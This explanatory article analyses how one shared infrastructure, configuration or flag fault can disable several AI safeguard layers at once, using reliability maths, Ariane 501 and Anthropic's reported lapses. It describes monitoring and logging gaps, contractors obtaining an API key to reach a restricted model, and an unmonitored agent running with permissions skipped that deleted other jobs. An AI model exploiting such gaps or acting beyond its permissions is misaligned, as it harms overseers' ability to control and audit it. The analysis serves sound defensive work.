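# How one infrastructure, configuration or update failure can disable several AI safeguards at once

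## The layers that protect a deployed AI model and the systems they share

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their AI models in data centres, and people use the models over the internet through a chat page or a programming interface (API). To guard against misuse, the companies limit who may use the models, filter inputs and outputs, keep records for staff to check, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Each measure that prevents or detects harm is a safeguard layer.

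Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Every layer misses something, so designers use several and count on one to stop what the others let through. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for layering safeguards around language models: training cannot guarantee that a model will tell instructions from data in every context, and prompt filters miss some attacks and block some harmless requests.

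Layered protection depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If one cause disables two or more of them, which is called a common-mode failure, a model with five layers may be little safer than a model with one. The easiest way to find such causes is to follow a single request through the system. Developers publish a good deal about their classifiers but much less about the infrastructure around them, so the steps below follow a typical order, and the details differ between companies.

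### The path of one harmful request

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted chatbot for help making a biological weapon. The message first reaches a gateway, the server that receives incoming traffic. The gateway checks the login or API key against an identity and permission service, which records who each user is and what each account may do. This check, called access control, is the first safeguard layer. It catches banned users, stolen keys the company has cancelled, and accounts that send requests faster than their limit allows, but it does not examine what the message means.

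The permission record can also determine which later checks apply. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards introduced with the company's model Claude Opus 4. They include a vetting process for organisations whose legitimate work overlaps with dangerous subjects. Organisations that pass can be exempted from some of the filters. The user in this example has no exemption, and the request moves on.

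A popular model runs as identical copies on many machines, and a router then sends the request to one with spare capacity. Routing also determines which version of the model answers and with which settings, though few people would consider it a safeguard. The gateway, router and model servers are all parts of the serving stack, the software and hardware that carry a request to a model and return its answer.

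The stack next builds the text the model will process. It combines the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and comes before the user's messages, with the conversation so far. A chat template joins these into one continuous text, using markers and layout to distinguish the operator's words from the user's. A system prompt acts as a safeguard layer when it includes instructions to decline certain subjects or distrust certain material. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests a stricter form, in which explicit markers enclose the user's text and the system prompt includes an instruction to treat everything inside them as data. This method adds almost no overhead and stops many attacks at the first attempt, but it depends on the model continuing to follow the instruction while processing text that an attacker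 wrote to undo it.

A safety classifier is a model or program that scores inputs or outputs for harm and can block them. An input classifier examines the request before the model answers. Anthropic's classifiers are language models. To train them, the company wrote rules that sort uses into prohibited, borderline and permitted, and generated artificial examples of each. In May 2025 the classifiers covered only biological weapons. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the generally released models also shipped with classifiers that block prohibited hacking work.

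Filters that need less compute can run before the classifier. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an input layer that cleans up stray characters and obvious typos, then rejects requests that match known attack patterns, so that more compute-intensive checks need not run on every request. The classifier scores the requests that reach it, and the stack blocks any that score above a threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a threshold gives the intended rate of false alarms only if the classifier's scores match how often harm occurs.

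A blunt request for a weapon would probably be stopped here, but one worded obliquely enough to score below the threshold goes on to the inference engine, the program that loads the model onto the chips and computes the answer. The engine produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampling step picks one. The safeguard at this step is the model's training, which has made a refusal, or a safe partial answer, the likely continuation of a dangerous request. Developers keep improving this layer. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger is apparent only from the wider context.

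If the model begins to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears. The first generation of Anthropic's system judged questions and answers separately, which attackers exploited by making each half look innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced that pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model produces them. Paid testers found 13 serious ways through the old system in 695,000 attempts and 2 in 226,000 through the new one, roughly half the rate, though the comparison is rough because there were so few successes. The new design needed about 50% more computation.

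Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by splitting the screening into two stages. A light first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier for a decision. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, the intermediate numbers it already computes while writing. The second check combines the probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, and that it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic.

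Whatever the outcome, the stack sends a record of the exchange to the log pipeline, the chain of programs that collects, stores and forwards these records. Logging prevents nothing by itself, but the records are used for offline monitoring, in which slower, more thorough programs review past conversations. Anthropic says these programs perform better than the real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for an answer, though they run too late to stop the individual reply. They also help the company estimate how often the real-time classifiers miss something. OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-6 Astra describes a related check on the model's own conduct. This check monitors for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and it runs separately from the reply and raises alerts.

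Human review is the last layer. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI uses AI agents and human checks to look for users involved in cyber or biological misuse, and can combine evidence from several accounts, which a classifier that scores one exchange cannot do. If reviewers conclude that the user in this example was seeking a weapon, they can close the account, and engineers can use the wording that worked to train a better classifier. Anthropic aims to do this retraining within days to weeks.

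### What the layers have in common

At least seven safeguards applied to the request: access control, the system prompt, the input classifier, the trained refusal, the output classifier, offline monitoring and human review. In operation, they depend on a much smaller number of shared systems, although they look separate on a diagram.

The gateway handles every request and usually labels it with the account that sent it, the product it came through, and whether it is internal traffic. Later checks often rely on those labels, so a gateway that wrongly marks public traffic as exempt could disable both the input and output classifiers even if neither is faulty.

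Many of those labels depend on the identity and permission service, which admits users, records exemptions, and controls which staff can open the logs. An error in this service can block features that should be available or enable ones that should be off. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) records that for about 21 hours, features tied to permissions on business and education accounts went missing or came on although administrators had switched them off.

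Another shared system is the configuration store, the database from which running software reads its settings. It may hold the system prompt, the classifier thresholds, the list of exempt accounts, the sampling settings and the choice of what to log. So one bad entry or failed read can affect almost every layer.

Less obviously, safeguards can share an inference engine with the model they guard, since classifiers that are language models need an engine too and a company has good reason to use the same one for everything. The probe in Anthropic's system is tied even more closely to the guarded model because it reads that model's internal activations. An engine fault that corrupted those activations could spoil both the model's answer and the probe's reading of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up different signals, which makes them a good pair against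 a clever attacker, but their finding does not cover engine faults.

Some designs use the same model to write an answer and to check it. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, the output check consists of the model re-reading its own answer in a fresh context, so a bad set of weights would impair both the answer and the check. An earlier version of that defence depended on a classifier to decide which requests were risky enough to need protection. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, as safe, and these went to the model with no defence. The final version applies its input protection to every request.

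Offline monitoring, human review and most classifier performance statistics depend on the log pipeline, so they stop if it does. A reviewer may then see an empty queue and assume that little was flagged that day.

| Safeguard layer | Shared systems it typically needs |
|---|---|
| Access control | Gateway, permission service, configuration store |
| System prompt | Configuration store, inference engine |
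| Input and output classifiers | Gateway labels, permission service, configuration store, inference engine |
| Trained refusal | Inference engine, configuration store (model version, sampling settings) |
| Offline monitoring | Log pipeline, configuration store |
| Human review | Log pipeline, permission service |

Every row also depends on the release process, the tests, approvals and installation steps through which a company changes its live systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that at OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees use the model outside the research environment, and again before the public uses it. Such a review covers the model and safeguards as they are at the time, but smaller changes continue for as long as the service runs.

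Sharing parts can still be a reasonable choice. Anthropic sells its models through other companies' platforms as well as its own, and it lists classifiers that are "consistent across environments" and uniform access controls among its protections there. If each platform had its own version, attackers could look for the weakest one. Reusing the model's activations also helped make screening all traffic affordable. But a mistake in a shared part affects every platform or safeguard that relies on it.

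### Code, configuration and weights

How fast a mistake spreads depends partly on what somebody changed. At most large companies, a colleague and automated tests check changes to the code that programmers write before release. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them, and they hold the model's knowledge and its learned tendency to refuse some requests. Nobody edits weights by hand, so changing them means training again or loading a different file.

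Classifiers have their own weights, which a developer can update after releasing the main model. Anthropic did this with the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. It revised the written rules, used them to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and verified that it still generally triggered on harmful content while letting more harmless biology through.

Configuration means the settings that change how software behaves without changing its code. Thresholds are configuration, and in most systems so is the system prompt. Raising a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 could effectively disable it, even though its code and weights are the same as when it was tested. An operator can often make such a change on every server at once, in seconds, which is useful when a classifier starts blocking harmless requests such as chemistry homework.

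A feature flag is a setting that turns a behaviour on or off for some or all requests. Engineers use flags to try a new function on a small share of users, or to exempt internal tests from checks meant for the public. One flag can also turn off more than one safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag that turned off both blocking and logging on part of Anthropic's traffic for eleven months.

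Some of the strongest safeguards consist almost entirely of settings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends fixed rules wherever a developer can express a protection outside the model. These include lists of permitted network addresses, spending limits, read-only access by default, and human approval for irreversible actions. Such rules do not depend on the model reasoning well, and clever phrasing cannot get around them. Classifiers and trained refusals give only probabilistic protection, and a good attacker can search for wording that evades them. Using both kinds of safeguard is sound advice against attackers, but it helps less against a bad configuration change, because the fixed rules and the classifier thresholds may be kept in the same store.

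### The machines that answer and the systems that run them

Operators manage thousands of servers through a control plane, the systems that configure, start, update and stop them. The servers that answer requests form the data plane. Many companies build this arrangement on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing groups of servers known as clusters. The blogger Vonng, relaying a write-up by OpenAI, describes hundreds of such clusters around the world, with a control plane that manages them and a data plane that runs work such as model inference.

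Because the data plane is separate from the control plane, it can often keep running for a while after the control plane fails. The chatbot keeps answering with the last settings it received, so users notice nothing, but staff can no longer tighten a filter or withdraw a model. A working control plane also poses a risk, because it distributes wrong instructions as efficiently as correct ones.

Developers also build central controls specifically for safety. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every inference job across the company's research machines and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 日本時事新聞 explains that the halt takes effect in the inference infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. That is a strong argument for a shared control, but it also means that a great many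 jobs now rely on one system. OpenAI has designed the system so that the research models stop producing output if Control Room itself goes down.

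## When several safeguards fail from one cause, and how much it matters

Two safeguards that depend on the same system are exposed to the same fault, but a common-mode failure happens only when that fault occurs and both stop working. Engineers have argued over most parts of the term's definition.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, report that common-cause failures still have no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. Many engineers prefer the term "common-cause failure". Garcia, in *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses it whenever one event or cause makes more than one structure, system or component in a plant fail. For Garcia, common-mode failure is the type in which the parts fail in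 the same way. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in an international vocabulary of electrical terms, also requires that the parts fail in the same way and from a single cause. But IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, which reproduces a definition from an ISO technical report, requires only that the failures look alike, even if their causes differ.

For AI safeguards, a shared cause matters more than whether the failures are alike. If one setting stops a classifier from blocking and a log from recording, the operator loses two layers at once, even though they fail in different ways. The definition therefore requires two or more layers to fail from one shared cause, but not in the same way, which makes it as broad as Garcia's "common-cause failure".

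"Failure" also needs a definition, since every classifier misses something even when it works normally. Garcia defines it as losing the ability to function within acceptance criteria. By that standard, a classifier that its developer accepted at a 5% miss rate is working when it misses 5%. If someone raises its threshold and it misses 60%, it has failed, even though it still runs and reports no error.

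Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, which engineers could correct to stop the failure recurring. The coupling factor is whatever the components have in common that lets one fault reach them all, such as the same software, staff or procedures. If a mistyped exemption disables two classifiers, the typing error is the root cause and the configuration store that both classifiers read is the coupling factor. An operator can address either one, by making fewer mistakes or sharing fewer parts.

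### Similar failures and borderline cases

In a cascade, one layer's failure brings down the next. Suppose an input classifier crashes, the stack repeatedly resends the waiting requests, and the extra load overwhelms the output classifier. A barrier between the two classifiers would help in this case, but not against a bad setting that both read directly. Sources differ on whether cascades count as common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen cite a 1980 definition by Smith and Watson that excludes them, whereas Garcia's list of causes includes corrupted data passing from one faulty channel to others.

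A single incident can contain both kinds of failure. In Anthropic's eleven-month lapse, the flag directly turned off blocking and logging, which was a common-mode failure. Review then failed as a consequence because, as The Next Web reports, the flagged traffic never reached any review mechanism.

Independent failures can also coincide. If two layers are each off 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be off together about 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. An operator who finds they were off together for 40 hours in a year should look for a shared cause. Statisticians use the term positive dependence when the probability of two failures occurring together is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

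If only one layer is weakened, the case is simpler because the others still work at full strength against a harmful request. An attack that gets past every layer is harder to classify. For example, a request in a rare dialect might match no known attack pattern, resemble nothing in the classifier's training data, and fall outside what the model learned to refuse. If those gaps arose separately, each layer failed for a different reason, and no single repair would close them all.

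Flaws in different safeguards may not have arisen separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI models write, defend and test, and argues that similar models share blind spots, so the builder can introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never covers. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A shared blind spot has a common cause, but it lets through only particular requests, while a switch in the wrong position lets through everything, so the two belong in different parts of the calculation below.

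A routing error that skips only the input classifier disables one layer, leaving the trained refusals and every other check working. If the same error also skips the output classifier, it is a common-mode failure even though the model still refuses, because the definition requires only two layers to fail. But counting layers is partly a convention. Anthropic's newer exchange classifier does the work of the older input and output pair, so an error that skipped it would disable only one layer but leave users just as exposed. Identifying which checks still run on a request is therefore more useful than counting the layers that failed.

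Safeguards can also fail from one cause at different times. A bad release might stop the logs on Monday and the classifier on Thursday, and the two would then fail together only for requests that arrive while both are down. If two classifiers contain the same bug but no request has triggered it yet, that would be a fault in Garcia's terms, not a failure.

### Ariane 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. In *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), an inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to two guidance units.

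Each unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran as a backup, which the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. The two had identical hardware and software.

During the flight, the software tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias to another format, but the number was too large and the conversion produced an error. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an error and protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but this was wrong for the horizontal bias. As its specification required after any error, each unit reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor. The backup stopped first and the active unit almost immediately afterwards, so the main computer had no working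 unit to switch to.

Both units ran the same calculation on the same flight and reached the same error. Neither unit brought down the other, so this was not a cascade. Lions describes the result as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

The shutdown rule made sense for the random hardware faults its designers had in mind. If a chip breaks, it is safest to turn that unit off and use the spare, whose chip is probably fine. But Lions found that the Ariane programme tended to plan only for random hardware faults, and a spare does not protect against a design error it shares. Similarly, running a classifier on two servers protects against a broken server but not against a bad threshold that both copies read.

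The calculation was not needed, because it belonged to an alignment function that had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5. Engineers had kept the function from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, and where it had been useful once, in 1989. The remedies in the European Space Agency's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include turning the function off after lift-off and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data.

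### How much a shared failure adds

In theory, using several independent safeguards makes harm very unlikely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a case in which each safety technique fails with probability 0.1 and harm requires all of them to fail at once. With ten independent techniques, the probability that all of them fail is one in ten billion.

To include shared failures, let q be the share of traffic on which all layers are off. Every harmful request in that share gets through. In the remaining share, 1 − q, a harmful request gets through only if each layer misses it, and for independent layers that probability is the product of their miss rates. The total probability P that a harmful request gets through is therefore:

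P = q + (1 − q) × (miss rate of layer 1 × miss rate of layer 2 × …)

Three independent layers that each miss 5% together let through 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If all three are off for 0.5% of traffic, the share let through rises to about 0.51%, which is about 41 times as high. The table shows how much different remedies would reduce it.

| Situation | q | Miss rate per layer | Harmful requests that get through |
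|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, never all off | 0 | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Three layers, sometimes all off | 0.5% | 5% | 0.512% |
| Every miss rate halved | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.502% |
| Fourth layer added, which the same fault disables | 0.5% | 5% | 0.501% |
| q cut tenfold | 0.05% | 5% | 0.062% |
| Fourth layer added, which stays on | 0.5% | 5% | 0.026% |

Halving every miss rate would be a big achievement for a classifier team, but it would lower the total by only about 2%. Cutting q tenfold would lower the total about eightfold. Adding a fourth layer would lower it by about 2% if that layer depends on the same switch as the others, and twentyfold if it works independently of that switch.

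Partial failures do less damage. If the fault turns off two of the three layers and the third still catches 95% of harmful requests, the total share of harmful requests that get through is about 0.037%, three times what it would be if the layers never failed together.

The value of q depends on how often lapses occur, how long they last and how much of the traffic they affect. Suppose a lapse occurs once every five years and affects all traffic. The layers are off about 18% of the time if it lasts eleven months, but only about 0.05% of the time if it lasts a day. A synthetic probe, a test request with a known correct outcome, could therefore cut q more than three-hundredfold by revealing the lapse within a day, even if lapses stayed just as frequent.

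The eleven months come from Anthropic's lapse, but the 18% is not an estimate for that company, because the five-year interval is an assumption and the lapse affected only the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on the models. It is hard to know how often such lapses happen, partly because a fault that stops the logs also goes unrecorded. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

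The formula also depends on harmful requests arriving at an even rate. An attacker who notices that the filters are off will probably send more harmful requests, which would make the share that meet no safeguard larger than q.

### The beta-factor model and the dispute over software

Reliability engineers can calculate the probability of shared failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every component in its group. Beta (β) is the fraction that are shared. If a component fails with probability Q, the probability of a shared failure is βQ and the probability of a separate one is (1 − β)Q.

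Suppose two components back each other up, each fails 1% of the time, and 10% of each one's failures come from a shared cause (β = 10%). The probability that both fail from separate causes is 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%. The probability that both fail from a shared cause is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if the failures were fully independent.

The same reasoning gives q. If each layer is off 1% of the time, and half of that time is due to a cause that turns off every layer, q is 0.5%. For faults that stay hidden until the next test, Rausand and Lundteigen give the shared part as βλτ/2, where λ is the rate at which such faults arise and τ is the time between tests. On average, a fault stays hidden for half that time, so testing twice as often halves the shared risk.

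β is difficult to estimate, and engineers rely on failure records, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has 37 questions on matters such as separation, diversity and training. It gives values of β from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on those decisions. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary.

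The basic model also assumes that a shared failure disables the whole group, which suits AI safeguards poorly. A classifier may share a configuration store with the system prompt and an inference engine with the model. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that lets a component belong to several groups, with a separate β for each. This is closer to how a serving stack works, but it still assumes identical components, and AI safeguards include things as different as trained refusals and logs.

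For software, Shorthill and colleagues allow β to be as high as 0.999, because redundant copies of one program contain the same defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applied similar scoring to a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For one set of processors, β was 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software, so in the model, more than half of their software failures come from shared causes. Analysts derived these values by scoring the quality of the system's defences, not by counting failures, so the values are structured judgement more than measurement.

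Many engineers doubt that such numbers mean much for software. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, points out that hardware failure rates usually come from experience with ageing and wear. Software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the start. Shorthill and colleagues explain that a program fails when particular conditions activate a hidden defect. It fails every time those conditions occur and never otherwise, so it has no failure rate of its own.

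A failure rate estimated from past operation can mislead when conditions change. Ariane 5 used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4, so an estimate based on the earlier flights would have been reassuring. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and both guidance units failed on its first flight. Similarly, a bad classifier threshold causes a failure on every affected request until someone corrects it, and last year's record is a poor guide if staff now change settings twice as often.

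The usual reply is that a rough number can still rank remedies. A committee of the US National Academies acknowledged the controversy over whether software fails randomly but agreed that analysts could use a software failure probability to judge how much digital failures contribute to a plant's overall risk. It considered this better than leaving software out. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a similar use for hardware and other components. Analysts first assign a deliberately pessimistic β, such as 0.1, to see which groups of components could matter, and then study those groups in detail. They also vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusions change.

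The three-layer example passes that kind of test quite well. Cutting q tenfold helps more than halving every miss rate whenever q is above about 0.012%, or a little over an hour a year. A developer can therefore choose between the two remedies without a precise q, as long as it knows whether all its safeguards are likely to be off for more than an hour in a typical year.

The ranking may not hold if the layers share blind spots. Suppose the first layer still misses 5%, but the second misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses half of what remains. Then 1.25% of harmful requests get through even when all three are on, and with q at 0.5% the total is 1.74%. Cutting q tenfold lowers the total to 1.30%, while halving the first layer's miss rate lowers it to 1.12%, so better detection helps more. A developer can check for shared blind spots by running the same attacks against every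 layer and counting how many of one layer's misses the next layer catches.

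## Flags and exemptions that switch off blocking and logging together

Anthropic is one of the few companies to have published details of a single failure that disabled several of its AI safeguards. Its *Risk Report*, released on 14 August 2026, describes an eleven-month lapse in which one flag turned off both blocking and logging. It also describes two smaller incidents in which contractors or AI agents worked outside the usual checks.

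### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic runs what it calls human feedback platforms, where people outside the company talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web, the biological classifiers the company introduced in May 2025 did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026.

About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,660 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors". This label corresponds to the company's threat model for known chemical and biological weapons, which its first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes as a danger from individuals or small groups with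 limited resources. A footnote in the August report adds that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers, would have been enough.

Anthropic had intended the flag behind the lapse only for internal use. The flag also suppressed the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the only way to find suspicious exchanges later was to search the raw transcripts.

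The flag did not change the models, so they would still have refused whatever they had been trained to refuse. But developers add classifiers because people can talk a model out of refusing, and some of these contractors were paid to do that.

### The search through the transcripts

Anthropic still had transcripts from the platforms, so it could search them after it found the gap. It prompted another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag harmful biological content and ran it on every message a person had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from people whose job was to ask dangerous questions.

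| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Transcripts that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short, and it reasons that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over weeks.

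The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that single exchanges are so harmless. Someone stuck at one step might need only one good answer. A contractor with months of access could also have spread a long project over many brief conversations, so their brevity is reassuring only if reviewers also looked at what each person asked over time.

The review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic notes in a footnote that a red-teaming job is good cover for an attacker, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, a random sample of that size would be consistent with as many as 34 bad transcripts among the 378, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the rest would be of limited help, because red-teamers are supposed to make dangerous requests, and the text alone may not show whether someone wanted to test the model or use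 the answer.

The review also could not recover what the missing classifiers would have flagged at the time. It used Sonnet 5's judgement instead, so any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 missed remains unread. The search shows that misuse was not both common and obvious, but it cannot rule out that some occurred.

Outside scrutiny has also been limited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some powers over the company's governance, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different section, on whether models might act against their developers' wishes. It is based only on the report, not on Anthropic's records.

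Anthropic's February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among the safeguards behind that rating. But when Anthropic published the report, contractors it had not vetted were working without the classifiers. This discovery led the company to raise its rating for that period to low, and it now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

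Anthropic seems right to suspect that it has other gaps it does not know about. The same report discloses that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing. Besides the mistakes themselves, thezvi worries about how long they often last and the scale at which they apply.

### How an internal exemption reaches outsiders

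Developers have good reasons to exempt some traffic from their classifiers. For example, a researcher measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests has to see the model's own answers, which a blocking classifier would hide. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy web page (Anthropic, 2026) allowed for adjusted safeguards in cases such as safety testing, with vetting as the "compensating control". Before loosening any safeguard, the company would judge how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work was. On the feedback platforms, the contractors got the exemption without Anthropic's vetting.

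An engineer could have a sensible reason to switch off logging as well, though this looks harder to justify than switching off blocking. Reviewers have limited time, and internal testing produces a lot of alarming text. In Anthropic's search, 1,135 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, or 95%, came from its own teams or from red-teaming exercises. Hiding test traffic from the review queue saves a lot of work, as long as everything hidden is test traffic.

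A flag such as "internal" usually records where a request came from, for example one of the company's own tools, but the exemption is meant for requests sent by employees. The flag works as intended while only employees use the tool. If the company then opens the tool to contractors, or an engineer sets up a new platform by copying an old one's settings, outsiders inherit an exemption that nobody decided to give them. Nothing breaks, so nobody has a reason to check the flag again. Anthropic's platforms were open to this confusion because its own teams and the vendors' contractors sent requests through the same infrastructure.

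Suppose a contractor on such a platform asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The request carries the internal flag, so the stack does not block it. The model either answers or refuses, and neither looks like a fault. If only the blocking were off, the classifier's alarm would still go into the log, and someone would eventually ask why the model had answered a request the classifier had scored as dangerous. With the logging off too, the reviewers' queue stays empty, just as it would if 50,000 people had never asked anything dangerous.

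Monitoring often catches a fault because a number suddenly changes. For example, an alert can go off when a classifier that normally blocks 200 requests a day blocks none. Anthropic's gap began when the classifiers launched, so the feedback platforms never had a normal level of blocks or alarms to drop from.

Tests of the public product could not have revealed the gap either. A tester who uses the ordinary chat page or the API sends requests without the internal flag, so the classifiers handle them as designed. In February Anthropic said it assessed its classifiers through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and through other red-teaming. Such tests measure how well a classifier resists attack on the routes where it runs. More attempts on the public product would have made that measurement more precise, but they would not have tested the feedback platforms. Thezvi concludes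 from this that if someone reports having beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they bypassed them rather than found a clever prompt that got through.

A synthetic probe would have exposed the problem, but only if it was sent from an account with the problem. If Anthropic had sent one obviously prohibited request from an ordinary contractor account in May 2025, it would have seen that day that the request wasn't blocked.

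### A leaked key and unmonitored agents

Anthropic learned of a second problem with the feedback platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. The contractors used the key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which the company had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

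The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says the contractors obtained no model weights or customer data and did not breach its core networks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog, adds that the access ran through the vendors' environment, not the production API.

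The flaw itself bypassed only access control, but it mattered more because the model the contractors reached had no classifier behind that barrier. Anthropic responded quickly, ninety minutes after an outside tip, but its own systems had not led it to the problem in the weeks before. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk of weapons misuse low. Thezvi agrees, and worries more that someone could have collected the model's answers to train a competing model.

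In the other incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated offline monitoring did not cover that use either. Old instructions that nobody had revisited then led the agent to start more agents with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

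Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that setting removes every permission prompt at once, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but people get tired of clicking "approve" and stop paying attention to what they are approving. They can instead run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage, but this takes more work than the setting because someone has to configure each new capability.

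So the new agents could act without asking, and they too were unmonitored. One of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster, which staff discovered when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

The old instructions removed the permission prompts, but the monitoring gap already existed for that employee, so the fault differed slightly from the one on the feedback platforms. The effect was similar, since the agents with the fewest restrictions were also the ones nobody was watching. The outcome was worse in one respect, because Anthropic had nothing to search after the agents' mistake, whereas it could search the contractors' transcripts because the flag had not stopped it from keeping them.

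How long a company keeps transcripts therefore limits what it can learn from a lapse. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, mainly to spot misuse spread over many requests. That is an improvement where it previously kept no data, but if an eleven-month lapse affected traffic with 30-day retention, a later review could cover only about the last tenth of the lapse.

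### Exemptions that are harder to forget

The simplest remedy is to make exemptions narrow and temporary. A developer can exempt a named account from a named classifier for a set period, such as 90 days, instead of exempting everything marked "internal". An exemption created in May 2025 would then have ended in August. Without a renewal, the classifiers would have started blocking, and someone whose work stopped would have complained. From that complaint, the developer would have learned about both the exemption and the person relying on it. An expiry date on the agents' permission to skip prompts would have had a similar effect on the old instructions.

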